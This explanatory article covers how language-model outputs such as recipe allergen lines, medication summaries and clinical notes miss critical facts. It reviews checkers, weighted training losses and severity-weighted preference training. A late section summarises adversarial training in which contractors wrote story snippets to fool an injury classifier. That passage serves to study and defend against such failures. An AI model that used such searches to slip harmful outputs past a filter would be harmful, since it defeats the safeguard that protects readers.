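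Suppose the model has written a noodle recipe that ends with "Contains wheat and soy."

| Words in the recipe | Expands to | Allergens |
|---|---|---|
| 250 g dried udon | Wheat flour, salt | Wheat |
| 3 tbsp tahini | Ground sesame seeds | Sesame |
| 2 tbsp soya sauce | Soybeans, wheat, salt | Soy, wheat |
| 1 tsp Worcestershire | Vinegar, molasses, anchovies, spices | Fish |
| 1 tbsp chilli crisp | Depends on the brand | Unknown |

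The program compares the last column with the model's allergen line and finds that the line omits sesame and fish. Chilli crisp, a crunchy chilli oil, remains unresolved because some brands contain peanuts. The service could block the recipe until somebody names a brand, or print a peanut warning if the chance of peanuts exceeds the threshold set by its error costs.

The program has to search the whole recipe, because "scatter with toasted sesame seeds" may appear only in the last step of the method. It also has to break down every compound ingredient until only simple ones are left. Hummus breaks down into chickpeas, lemon juice and tahini, and the sesame appears only when the program breaks down the tahini too.

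Normalisation can fail on small differences in wording. In *The Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Transforming Unstructured Text* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.33 out of 1 for identifying the ingredients in recipes, but the scoring required exact matches and so penalised correct answers that were spelled differently. An allergen program with the same flaw would miss the sesame in "tahina" if its list included only "tahini". It should treat any name it can't match as unknown.

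Language models can break compound ingredients into their components, though older models did it unevenly. In *Improving Personalized Meal Planning with Large Language Models*, Kopitar, Bedrač and colleagues (2025) asked three models to find and break down the compound ingredients in 15 meal plans. With nutritionists as the reference, the models' average F1 scores for finding these ingredients ranged from 0.69 for Mixtral to 0.89 for Llama-3. When breaking them down, all three tended to leave out oils and seasonings, which would include sesame oil. Mixtral also had trouble with hummus and some dressings.

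Chatbot meal plans can have the same gap. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* reports that three reviewers found incomplete descriptions of composite foods in 20% of Gemini's outputs and 70% of Claude's. One plan offered Spanish flan without listing its ingredients, which normally include eggs and milk.

A recipe service can look up the compound ingredients it knows in a table and use a model to suggest what the others contain. If a person approves each suggestion before it enters the table, the service needs to work out the ingredients of each unfamiliar sauce only once.

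### A dose with a missing decimal point

Suppose a doctor's record for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis reads "methotrexate 7.5 mg PO once weekly" (PO means by mouth), and the model's summary tells the patient to take 75 mg by mouth every Monday. The program extracts the same fields from both texts and converts them to common units.

| Field | Record | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Methotrexate | Methotrexate | Match |
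| Amount per dose | 7.5 mg | 75 mg | Ten times too high |
| Route | By mouth | By mouth | Match |
| Doses per week | 1 | 1 | Match |

If the summary had said "7.5 mg every day", the amounts would have matched, but the last row would have shown seven doses instead of one.

A range rule can catch the tenfold error without the record. With a limit of, say, 25 mg a week, the rule blocks 75 mg. But if the doctor prescribed 2.5 mg and the summary says 25 mg, the dose is still ten times too high and the rule allows it. Comparing the summary with the record catches both errors. If the record itself is wrong, the summary repeats the mistake and only the range rule can catch it, so a careful developer uses both checks.

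The checking program can introduce its own errors. Programs often strip punctuation to make texts easier to compare. If the program removes full stops before it reads the numbers, a dose of 7.5 in the record becomes 75 and matches an incorrect dose of 75 in the summary, so the dangerous error passes the check. The program should read the numbers from the original text before it strips any punctuation.

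*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a prescription-reading app. The developers added a rule that checked doses against numbers in the nearby text. In one configuration, it repaired ten dose fields. But its fixed-size search window sometimes included a number from a neighbouring line, and the rule accounted for seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named medicines. On typed sheets, the app missed 25 medicines, and in 22 of those cases it had mistaken other text, such as a clinic's name or a piece of advice, for the drug. Telling the model to look only at prescription lines raised the share of medicines it found from 8% to 20%.

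Some prescription instructions, such as "take as directed", don't give a daily dose, so a program that produces one has invented it. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* includes such instructions in its test data, so that a program has to recognise when it should give no answer.

### Medication directions at Amazon Pharmacy

Pais and colleagues built MEDIC, a system that combined extraction, look-up, templates and blocking rules. At Amazon Pharmacy, a technician turns a doctor's directions into plain instructions and a pharmacist checks them. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the prescription back, the pharmacy counts the error as a near-miss. To reduce near-misses, MEDIC suggested instructions to the technician.

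It worked in three stages. First, hundreds of rules expanded abbreviations and corrected the format of the doctor's text. Then a small language model marked the verb, dose, route, frequency and any other information, such as "for pain". The team trained it to mark exactly what the doctor had written, even if that was wrong, so that the next stage could catch the mistake. Finally, a program filled gaps from the medicine catalogue and assembled the parts in a fixed order.

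Five rules could stop a suggestion. They applied if

- an extracted part conflicted with the catalogue (such as "apply" for a tablet),
- a part had more than one value,
- there was a dose but no verb,
- there was no frequency,
- there was no dose for a tablet or capsule.

The model that marked the parts was trained on 1,000 directions labelled by experts and 10,000 artificial ones made by recombining pieces of those. It mislabelled six of 160,484 items in a test, but the test directions were also made this way, so real prescriptions would probably be harder to label.

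On 1,200 real prescriptions, a competing model trained on 1.5 million examples to write the whole instruction itself made 1.51 times as many near-miss errors as MEDIC. MEDIC's blocking rules had withheld a suggestion in about 20% of cases. In the other 80%, the competing model made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. MEDIC's overall advantage therefore came from withholding suggestions on hard prescriptions, for which the competing model still wrote instructions and reported misleadingly high confidence. The comparison counted a withheld suggestion as no error, although a technician still had to write those instructions and could have made mistakes. For errors in dose or frequency alone, the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant.

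In live use, near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the pharmacy's earlier software. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. MEDIC could also compare a technician's typed instruction with the doctor's original, field by field. It flagged 95.1% of past errors in an offline test, but Pais and colleagues acknowledge that its live performance differed. They also restricted the study to directions with one dose and one frequency, which make up more than 98% of the total, but the rest carry a higher risk.

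MEDIC is now a historical system, and the general chatbots it was compared with used models from 2023. Later work has kept to similarly narrow tasks. According to a systematic review, *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, screening directions for errors may be a more tractable use of language models than having them reason about drug safety on their own, partly because the results can be checked against structured reference data. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, studied models working alongside clinicians. Their study found that a model and a physician together detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone, according to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*.

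### Why missing warnings are harder to find

A missing warning gives a checker nothing to look up, so the checker has to know from somewhere else that the warning belongs there.

Language models are poor at noticing what is missing when they reread a text. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on lists of acceptable answers, some with wrong entries added and others with correct entries removed. In one version of the test, a leading model scored 0.28 above chance on the wrong additions but only 0.04 above chance on the omissions. When two entries were missing, models recovered them 10% to 15% of the time, yet they suggested about 1.1 additions to complete lists. More capable models were more willing to add entries but no better at finding the missing ones. A recipe service that asks a model "Have you forgotten any allergens?" may therefore get more false warnings but few of the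 missing ones.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could tell what someone had removed from a document. They did badly, and did worse when less was missing, which suggests they would probably struggle to notice a single word missing from a recipe. They did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. That is another reason to give every text a fixed allergen slot, where missing information is easier to see.

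The more dependable remedy is to list the required facts before reading the text. The list comes from the expanded ingredients for a recipe, the doctor's record for a patient summary, and a table of dangerous combinations for a cleaning tip. The checker then searches the text for each fact in turn, because "Does the allergen line include sesame?" is much easier to answer than "What is missing?"

*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* includes a case where such a list would have helped. A doctor's discharge instructions covered changes to six medicines, including the blood thinner warfarin. One model's version left out all medication instructions. A second model's version kept the blood thinners and mentioned that the patient had started metoprolol, but left out the instruction to stop atenolol, the drug that metoprolol replaced. A checker that searched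 only for the names of new drugs would have passed the second version, and the patient might have taken both metoprolol and atenolol. The list needs to include an action for each drug (start, stop or change) as well as its name.

Models can omit such facts even when they have room to include them. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, asked seven small open models for discharge summaries of up to 1,000 characters. Depending on the model, 29% to 55% of the summaries fully covered the follow-up actions, though many were well below the limit. GPT-4 graded the summaries, and the models tested are now old.

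### Omissions and inventions in clinical notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest manual counts of both kinds of error. In 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations per experiment. Fifty doctors reviewed the resulting 450 notes on a platform called CREOLA. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

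The doctors marked a sentence in a note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They marked a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant and the note left it out. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences reviewed | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
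| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (16.7% of the errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The two percentages in the second row have different denominators, so they don't show how much more common omissions were. Counting errors per note makes the comparison clearer. Asgari and colleagues correctly emphasise that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A hospital that checked its notes only for unsupported statements would have missed most of the major errors. About a third of the major omissions concerned the patient's background, a category that includes medicines and allergies.

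Changing the prompt greatly reduced major errors. One revised prompt required the model always to record whether the patient had drug allergies, and to list each medicine with its dose, frequency and purpose. Major omissions over 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, and major hallucinations from four to one. In another series, where the model had to fill in a fixed set of fields, better instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to none. Each result comes from only 25 consultations, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company that hosts CREOLA.

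Extraction increased major errors in one experiment, in which the model broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. Major hallucinations rose from four with the earlier of those two prompts to 25, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. Any fact lost in the first step was unavailable in the second. Extracted facts are safer as a checklist, with the model writing the note from the full transcript, because a faulty checklist then can't remove anything from the note.

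### Noticing a problem without identifying it

A checker can be right that a patient's medicines need attention and wrong about what to change. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, review the coded health records of patients in north-west England. The model had no drug database or guidelines to consult. The researchers selected 277 patients to cover a range of risk and complexity, and an expert clinician judged the model's findings for each.

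The clinician found a problem in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%. It also correctly flagged nothing in 59 of the 71 patients without a problem. But it identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and proposed a fully correct intervention for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 correct all-clears, the model's whole output was right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

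The 100% figure also doesn't reflect omissions, because a patient counted as detected if the model raised at least one issue, even if it missed another. In 28 patients, everything the model raised was correct but it missed something else. In several cases it did not flag that a patient on methotrexate had no prescription for folic acid, which doctors usually add to reduce side effects. A recipe checker scored the same way would get full marks on a dish containing wheat and sesame even if it flagged only the wheat.

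Checking a drug reference would have prevented some of the errors. At various times, the model said that Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, contained a blood thinner, was a calcium channel blocker or was an opioid. But only 25 of the 178 failures (14%) were factual. Most of the rest came from misjudging the patient's circumstances or how doctors prescribe. One woman's record listed ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, and the model recommended stopping the smaller one as a duplicate, as a simple rule against duplicates would also have done. But her doctor had intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides.

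The clinician may have judged the model too favourably, because the clinician saw its output before giving a verdict. To estimate the effect, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient and used how often its verdicts changed to calculate that they would match its first answers about 87.8% of the time. The clinician agreed with those first answers 95.7% of the time, and the researchers treat the gap as a minimum estimate of how far the output swayed the clinician. A reviewer who lists the critical facts before reading the model's version avoids this problem.

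### Checkers that share the writer's mistakes

A model that leaves sesame out of a recipe's allergen warning because it doesn't connect tahini with sesame will probably miss the error when asked to check the recipe. A fresh prompt may catch a slip, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge.

Two checkers can also share a faulty source. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a system that audits prescriptions using a drug knowledge base. Its developers tested it on 100 hospital patients, with five checks on each. They treated a senior pharmacist's answers as correct, but the pharmacist had search results from the same knowledge base. If the knowledge base lacked a warning, the system and the pharmacist could both miss it, and the test would record that they agreed.

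Some checkers hardly use the source. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, tested programs that judge whether a statement fits a patient's X-ray report and a cited reference text. A simple word-matching program that never received the report separated good statements from bad ones better than any of the general-purpose language models on a standard measure, because the statement and the citation were often enough to tell them apart.

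To fix this, the researchers trained and tested checkers on pairs of cases with the same statement and citation but a different patient report. A checker that doesn't use the report can't tell such cases apart. The researchers set each checker to accept 90% of correct statements in a test set, then gave it AI-written statements that contradicted the report. Checkers trained without contradictions had passed the usual tests but accepted 83.0% of these statements, compared with an average of 23.9% for checkers trained with them.

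The same method was less successful with allergens in recipes. The trained checker accepted 49.3% of statements that the recipe contradicted, while word matching accepted 89.8%. A recipe service could run the paired test on its own checker by replacing the tahini in a recipe with yoghurt and seeing whether the verdict on "contains sesame" changes.

A second, different model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In the invented recipe service, Model B leaves out 500 of 5,000 sesame warnings a month. Suppose a second model also misses 10% of the sesame recipes, and the service prints a warning whenever either model finds sesame. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 50 recipes a month will lack the warning. If both fail on the same obscure sauces, up to 500 could lack it, and the second model might add nothing.

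The extra false warnings matter less. If the second model gives as many as Model B, the total rises from 95 to at most 190. With the service's error cost of 500 for a missing warning, 50 missing and 190 false warnings give a total error cost of 25,190 a month, about half that of Model A alone. But if both models miss the warning on more than 101 recipes, Model A alone has the lower error cost. The overlap between the models' mistakes therefore matters more than the second model's overall accuracy.

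On the NOHARM medical benchmark, models gave less harmful advice when different models reviewed each other's answers. But models from different companies train on much of the same public text, and may have learned from the same recipes without allergen lines. An ingredient table maintained by a person is less likely to have the same gaps. The service can measure how often two models miss the same allergen by deleting the warnings from recipes known to contain sesame, especially those with hummus, dressings and spice mixes, and counting how many get past both models. It should keep these recipes out of the prompts and training data. When it uses the checkers to estimate an error rate, it will also need to adjust the estimate for the checkers' own mistakes.

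## Training with more weight on critical facts

Developers can try to reduce the number of dangerous errors a checker has to catch by giving critical facts more weight than other words during training. This takes little more than a list of critical words and a small change to the training program. The evidence that it works comes mostly from small models and from tasks other than writing recipes.

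Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model worse at critical details, even when the training text suits the task. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation*, Vij, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several small models on Food.com recipes and measured what share of the listed ingredients appeared in the cooking instructions. After fine-tuning, Phi-2's share fell from 0.59 to 0.30, while its score for how detailed the steps were rose from 0.79 to 0.99.

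### A weighted loss

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all tokens. A weighted loss multiplies each penalty by a weight before averaging:

loss = (α₁ℓ₁ + α₂ℓ₂ + … + αₙℓₙ) / (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a token and α is the token's weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average.

Suppose a patient summary contains a 40-word sentence with one dose in it. For simplicity, assume that each word is one token and that the model's penalty is currently the same for every word.

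| | Weighted penalty for the dose | Weighted penalty for the other 39 words | Dose's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights 1 | 1 | 39 | 2.5% |
| Dose has weight 20 | 20 | 39 | 33.9% |

The dose's share of the loss shrinks again as the model learns. Once the penalty for the dose is a tenth of that for an average word, its share is only 4.9%, even with a weight of 20.

Developers can also give each part of the output its own loss. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a model that writes a long chain of reasoning and then a very short verdict on whether a text is safe. When the loss is averaged as usual, the reasoning and formatting far outweigh the verdict, so the developers used separate loss terms for the reasoning, verdict, explanation and formatting. A recipe service could likewise give the allergen line its own loss term.

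Weights can distort the probabilities a model learns, depending on where the developer puts them. If "weekly" and "daily" both have a weight of 20 wherever a dosing interval appears, the ideal probabilities stay the same, and errors there count more in training. But if only the answer "contains sesame" has extra weight, the model learns to overestimate how likely sesame is. In a group of recipes where 1% contain it, a weight of 20 multiplies the odds by 20, so the model learns a probability of about 17%.

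This distortion can be useful. If a model is trained with a weight of 500 on sesame answers and warns whenever its predicted probability of sesame exceeds 50%, it will in effect warn at a true probability of 0.2%, the threshold that follows from the service's error costs. But if the service also applies the 0.2% threshold to this model's predictions, it counts the error costs twice, and the model will warn at a true probability of about 0.0004%, so almost every recipe will carry a warning.

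### Choosing the words to weight

The developer can use the list of critical facts to identify which words need extra weight. Automatic methods exist, but many were designed for reasoning problems. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats a token in a worked solution as critical if replacing it makes the final answer wrong. A recipe has no final answer to check, so a developer would have to replace words in the allergen line and compare the result with an ingredient table.

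Other methods set the weights from the model's own probabilities. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that these methods have trouble distinguishing difficult tokens from noisy ones. One formula in the survey gives less weight to tokens with a higher penalty. In a recipe, it would reduce the weight of a sesame warning just when the model had given that warning a low probability.

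Weighting also can't repair faulty training text. As *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out, a non-negative weight can strengthen or weaken the push towards the word in the training text, but can't reverse it. If a training recipe with tahini is labelled "contains no sesame", a weight of 20 makes the model learn the error more strongly. If the recipe has no allergen line, there is no word to weight. The developer therefore first needs to give every training recipe a correct allergen line, including "none of the listed allergens" where that is true.

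### The air traffic control experiment

Chang and colleagues, who had 40 air traffic controllers rate the severity of errors, also compared weighted with ordinary training. Their main task involved reading rather than writing, as the model had to extract the actions and details, such as the altitude and runway, from a transcribed instruction to a pilot.

The controllers rated from 0 to 10 how serious it would be to miss each kind of detail. The researchers divided each kind's average rating by the highest average and rounded the results into a few tiers.

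| Detail | Average rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Callsign, altitude, runway | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Heading, waypoint, taxiway | 6.7 to 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Condition, such as "after landing" | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Radio frequency, speed | 2.6 to 3.9 | 0.4 |

They used these weights in a geometric score, which multiplies the parts of an answer together. For each action, the score is

exp( Σ wᵢ log(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

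where w is the weight of a detail, m is 1 if the model recovered it and 0 if not, and ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If the missed details carry a share s of the total weight, the score is roughly 10 to the power −5s. In one example, an aircraft has to turn to a new heading and contact the tower. Missing the radio frequency, a sixth of the weight, gives a score of 0.15, and missing the heading, a third of the weight, gives 0.02. A weighted average would have given 0.83 and 0.67. The size of the drop depends on ε, but Chang and colleagues report that the ranking of the models did not change when they varied it.

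They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,035 examples. One version used the ordinary loss, and the other put the highest weights on the tokens for altitude, heading, callsign and runway. The test used 500 instructions that air traffic controllers had labelled by hand.

| Qwen3-8B | Geometric score | Instructions fully recovered | Ordinary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
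| No fine-tuning | 0.109 | 8.0% | 0.308 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.515 | 39.6% | 0.700 |
| Weighted fine-tuning | 0.686 | 58.4% | 0.772 |

The weighted version also did better on ordinary F1, which counts all details equally, so its gain on critical details did not come from neglecting the rest. It beat every model that the researchers tested without fine-tuning or extra prompting. The best of those, GPT-5.4, scored 0.541.

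The weighted version went through the training data three times and the ordinary version only twice, so some of the gain may come from the extra pass. The largest improvement was in headings, where the share recovered rose from 20.8% to 67.7%, but this may partly reflect formatting. Models in the study often kept the heading number but put it with the words "turn left" instead of in its own field, which the scoring counted as a miss.

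Prompting a strong model achieved about as much as weighted training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given rules and worked examples but no fine-tuning, reached a geometric score of 0.707, while Qwen3-8B reached only 0.489 with the same kind of prompt. Developers with access to a strong model should try a better prompt first. Weighted training is more attractive for those who have to run a small model.

### More accurate, but more often too low

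Chang and colleagues' second task was to judge whether a pilot had repeated an instruction correctly. The model had to classify each of 1,000 repetitions as correct or as an error of high, critical or extreme risk. In training, the risk level had four times the weight of the explanation, and examples of extreme errors had almost three times the weight of correct repetitions.

The researchers also measured the dangerous downgrade rate, the share of all examples where the model chose a lower risk level than the correct one.

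| Model | Right risk level, before and after fine-tuning | Risk underestimated, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0%, then 93.0% | 24.0%, then 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2%, then 90.6% | 15.7%, then 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4%, then 93.6% | 3.1%, then 8.0% |

Fine-tuning made Llama far more accurate, but Llama also underestimated risk more often. This is possible because the downgrade rate ignores overestimates. A program that called every repetition extreme would be right only 10% of the time on this test, but it would never underestimate a risk. Before fine-tuning, Llama was wrong on 75.6% of the examples but too low on only 3.1%, so nearly all its errors were overestimates or unusable answers. Fine-tuning removed most of these errors, but the model also began underestimating the risk in some examples.

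(The final figures for Llama don't fit together exactly. A model that is right on 93.6% of examples can be too low on at most 6.4% of them, not 8.0%.)

The Qwen models underestimated risk less often after fine-tuning, but most of their remaining errors were still in the dangerous direction. For Qwen3-8B, underestimates made up 8.3 of the remaining 9.4 percentage points of error. The weighted loss does little to prevent this because it depends only on the probability the model assigns to the right level. It penalizes calling an extreme error "correct" no more than calling it "critical".

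After training, a developer can account for the difference between underestimates and overestimates by choosing the severity level with the lowest expected loss. If the model gives a 90% chance that a repetition is correct and a 10% chance that it contains a critical error, reporting a critical error is better when an underestimate is more than nine times as bad as an overestimate. Chang and colleagues did not report ordinary fine-tuning on this task, so the results don't show whether the weights made underestimates more or less common.

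### Severity weights in medicine

*Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It trained models to choose the next question to ask a patient. Two versions had the same starting point, training inputs and stopping rule, but one learned from a teacher that treated all diagnostic errors alike and the other from a teacher that gave severe errors more weight. The severity-weighted version scored lower on the measure of high-severity errors (0.0435 versus 0.0690) and had higher accuracy (0.931 versus 0.913), although it asked slightly fewer questions. Each version had only one training run, so chance may have contributed to these differences.

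Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026) report results in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* that look stronger but are harder to interpret. They fine-tuned ten small models to answer patients' questions in Arabic, weighting each whole answer by how serious the complaint seemed. Their best setting gave critical complaints a weight of 1.5, neutral ones 1 and non-critical ones 0.5. With this setting, AraGPT2-Base scored 66.1%, compared with 59.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Widening the weights to 1.75 for critical complaints and 0.25 for non-critical ones gave worse results than this setting on all ten models.

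The evidence that moderate weights work best is weak, because the severity labels came from a classifier that was right only about 52% of the time. Each answer's weight is an average over the three categories, based on the classifier's probabilities. In the paper's three printed examples, those probabilities are so even that the best setting produces weights between about 0.95 and 1.02. If these examples are typical, the weights can hardly explain a gain of six points. Alansary and colleagues also give no separate score for critical complaints, where weighting should help most.

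### Whether the effect wears off

The main objection to weighted training is that the weights may have no effect on a large network. Weights have the clearest effect when a model can't get everything right, because they influence which errors it makes. A large network can often fit every training example, which leaves no training errors for the weights to influence.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how giving some training examples more weight affects a network that tells photos of cats from photos of dogs. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many photos the network labelled as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the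 label of a test photo, compared with 78% of models that had the same class weights but different random starting points. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

The likely explanation comes from theory about simpler networks. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. This gradually moves the boundary between the classes to where the gap is widest, which depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weighting's effect. But how much it restored depended on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to the harm an error causes.

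Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained it mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments with consistent results. But according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still help over a limited number of training steps by affecting the gap between classes and the balance of the training data.

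Fine-tuning a language model usually takes only a few passes through the training data. Chang and colleagues used between two and five, rather than 1,000. Much of the text is also impossible to predict perfectly, because nothing in a recipe determines whether its noodles are "silky" or "glossy", so the model always has errors to trade off against each other. But a patient's record completely determines the dose, so a large model may learn every dose in the training set, after which the extra weight has little effect. The objection is therefore more serious for critical facts than for the prose around them.

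The recent results suggest that weights can help in short fine-tuning, but not that the benefit lasts through longer training. A recipe service can test this by training with weights of 1, 5 and 20 and, after each pass through the training data, counting the missing and false warnings on recipes kept out of training. If the counts for the three versions converge, the service can stop training earlier or add new examples. Adding examples is probably better, since it can move the model's decision boundary even when weights can't.

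### Obtaining enough rare cases

Recipe collections contain few examples of most ingredients. In the Food.com data, Vij and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of the distinct ingredients appeared in 90% of the recipes. A random sample may therefore include many recipes with sesame oil but hardly any with halva, a sweet often made from tahini.

The simplest remedy is oversampling, which means repeating the rare cases in the training data. Sesame is in 5% of the invented service's recipes. If each of these appears five times, the share rises to 21%. This acts like giving sesame recipes a weight of five. It inflates the model's probabilities for sesame, so the service should raise its threshold from 0.2% to about 1% to compensate. Like weighting, oversampling adds no new examples, so a model can't learn from five copies of a hummus recipe that halva also contains sesame.

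Developers can also write pairs of texts that differ only in the critical fact. For example, one noodle recipe uses tahini and has a sesame warning, and the other uses yoghurt and has a milk warning. Since everything else is the same, the model can't get both warnings right by associating sesame with noodles. These pairs resemble the ones in the paired test for checkers, but they are used for training.

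The two texts also need to match in style. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes training a model to prefer reference answers to its own. The reference answers were often shorter and more structured, and the model learned to copy their length without becoming more accurate. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) therefore aligns the wording of the two texts so that training focuses on the clinical difference.

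### Searching for failures

A third source of rare cases is a deliberate search for inputs the model gets wrong. Training on these inputs is called adversarial training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an early and influential attempt. The models are now very old, but the experiment dealt with the same problem of avoiding rare harmful outputs in otherwise ordinary text.

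One model continued short stories by a sentence. A second, a classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story snippets, repeating the injurious ones up to five times and treating snippets that the labellers were unsure about as injurious. They then added three kinds of failure:

- 1,492 snippets that contractors wrote to fool the classifier,
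- 12,514 automatic paraphrases of such snippets,
- 4,904 rewrites made with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

The filter blocked a continuation if the classifier's estimate of the chance of injury exceeded a threshold, set between 0.17% and 0.21% depending on the version. If those estimates were accurate, this would amount to treating a missed injury as roughly 500 times as bad as a false alarm, which is close to the recipe service's ratio.

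Among about 100,000 new snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and each version of the classifier missed only two or three of those. Each version also blocked about a quarter of the harmless snippets. Raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, because the story model could write another sentence to replace a blocked one. A recipe service can likewise discard a recipe and generate another. Regenerating a patient summary is less helpful, since only one dose is right and a second attempt may repeat the same error.

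The low miss rate came from the strict threshold, not the search for failures. The original classifier, which had no adversarial training, also missed only two of the 2,447. The search did make the classifier harder to fool. The time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But they could still find failures, and many of their examples were borderline cases.

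The recipe service could search for failures by asking cooks to write recipes with sesame that the model fails to label, training on those recipes, and asking again. The service should reward cooks for finding obvious sesame dishes that the model misses, as well as obscure ones. Otherwise it may collect many disputes about traces of sesame in spice mixes and few failures on hummus.

### Preference pairs weighted by severity

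Preference training can discourage a dangerous text directly, which a weighted loss can't do. But even experts don't always prefer the safer text. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for harm and accuracy. The model they preferred most, GPT-OSS-120B, received a failing harm rating 18.0% of the time, while the third-placed model, DeepSeek-Chat, received one 5.0% of the time, though the models did not all answer the same questions. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than safety and accuracy did.

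Elhassan and colleagues corrected their ranking by reversing a preference whenever the clinician had rated the rejected answer as safer or more accurate. A recipe service could do the same before training. If a rater preferred a lively recipe that omitted its sesame warning to a duller one that included it, the service would mark the duller one as better.

The next step is to make serious errors count for more. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected text. Let Δ measure how far the model has shifted towards the preferred text since training began. DPO minimises the loss −log σ(βΔ), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β is a constant. The most direct way to include severity is to multiply each pair's loss by an error cost, so that a pair about a missing allergen counts more than a pair about a dull introduction.

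Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, used a margin instead. They trained a model that describes images to avoid mentioning things that aren't there, and their loss was

−log σ(β(Δ − λS))

where S is the severity of the error in the rejected text, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the margin. The more severe the error, the further the model has to shift to reach the same loss. On one measure of invented objects, the untrained model scored 53.0, ordinary DPO 37.7 and the best severity-margin version 36.0 (lower is better). On another benchmark, AMBER, ordinary DPO was slightly better, at 25.2 against 25.5. The versions also trained on different sets of pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of severity.

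The margin was probably too small to do much. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, even the most severe error increases the push on the model by no more than about 5%. The researchers also averaged the severity of all the errors in a text. On their scale of 1 to 3, a description with one major and two minor errors scores 1.67, less than a description with a single moderate error. Using the severity of the worst error in each text would avoid this.

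All the trained models covered slightly less of what was in the images. Saying less may be a reasonable way to avoid mistakes in a photo description, but in a recipe it could mean leaving out an allergen warning instead of naming the wrong allergen. The training pairs should therefore include texts that the rater rejected for leaving something out.

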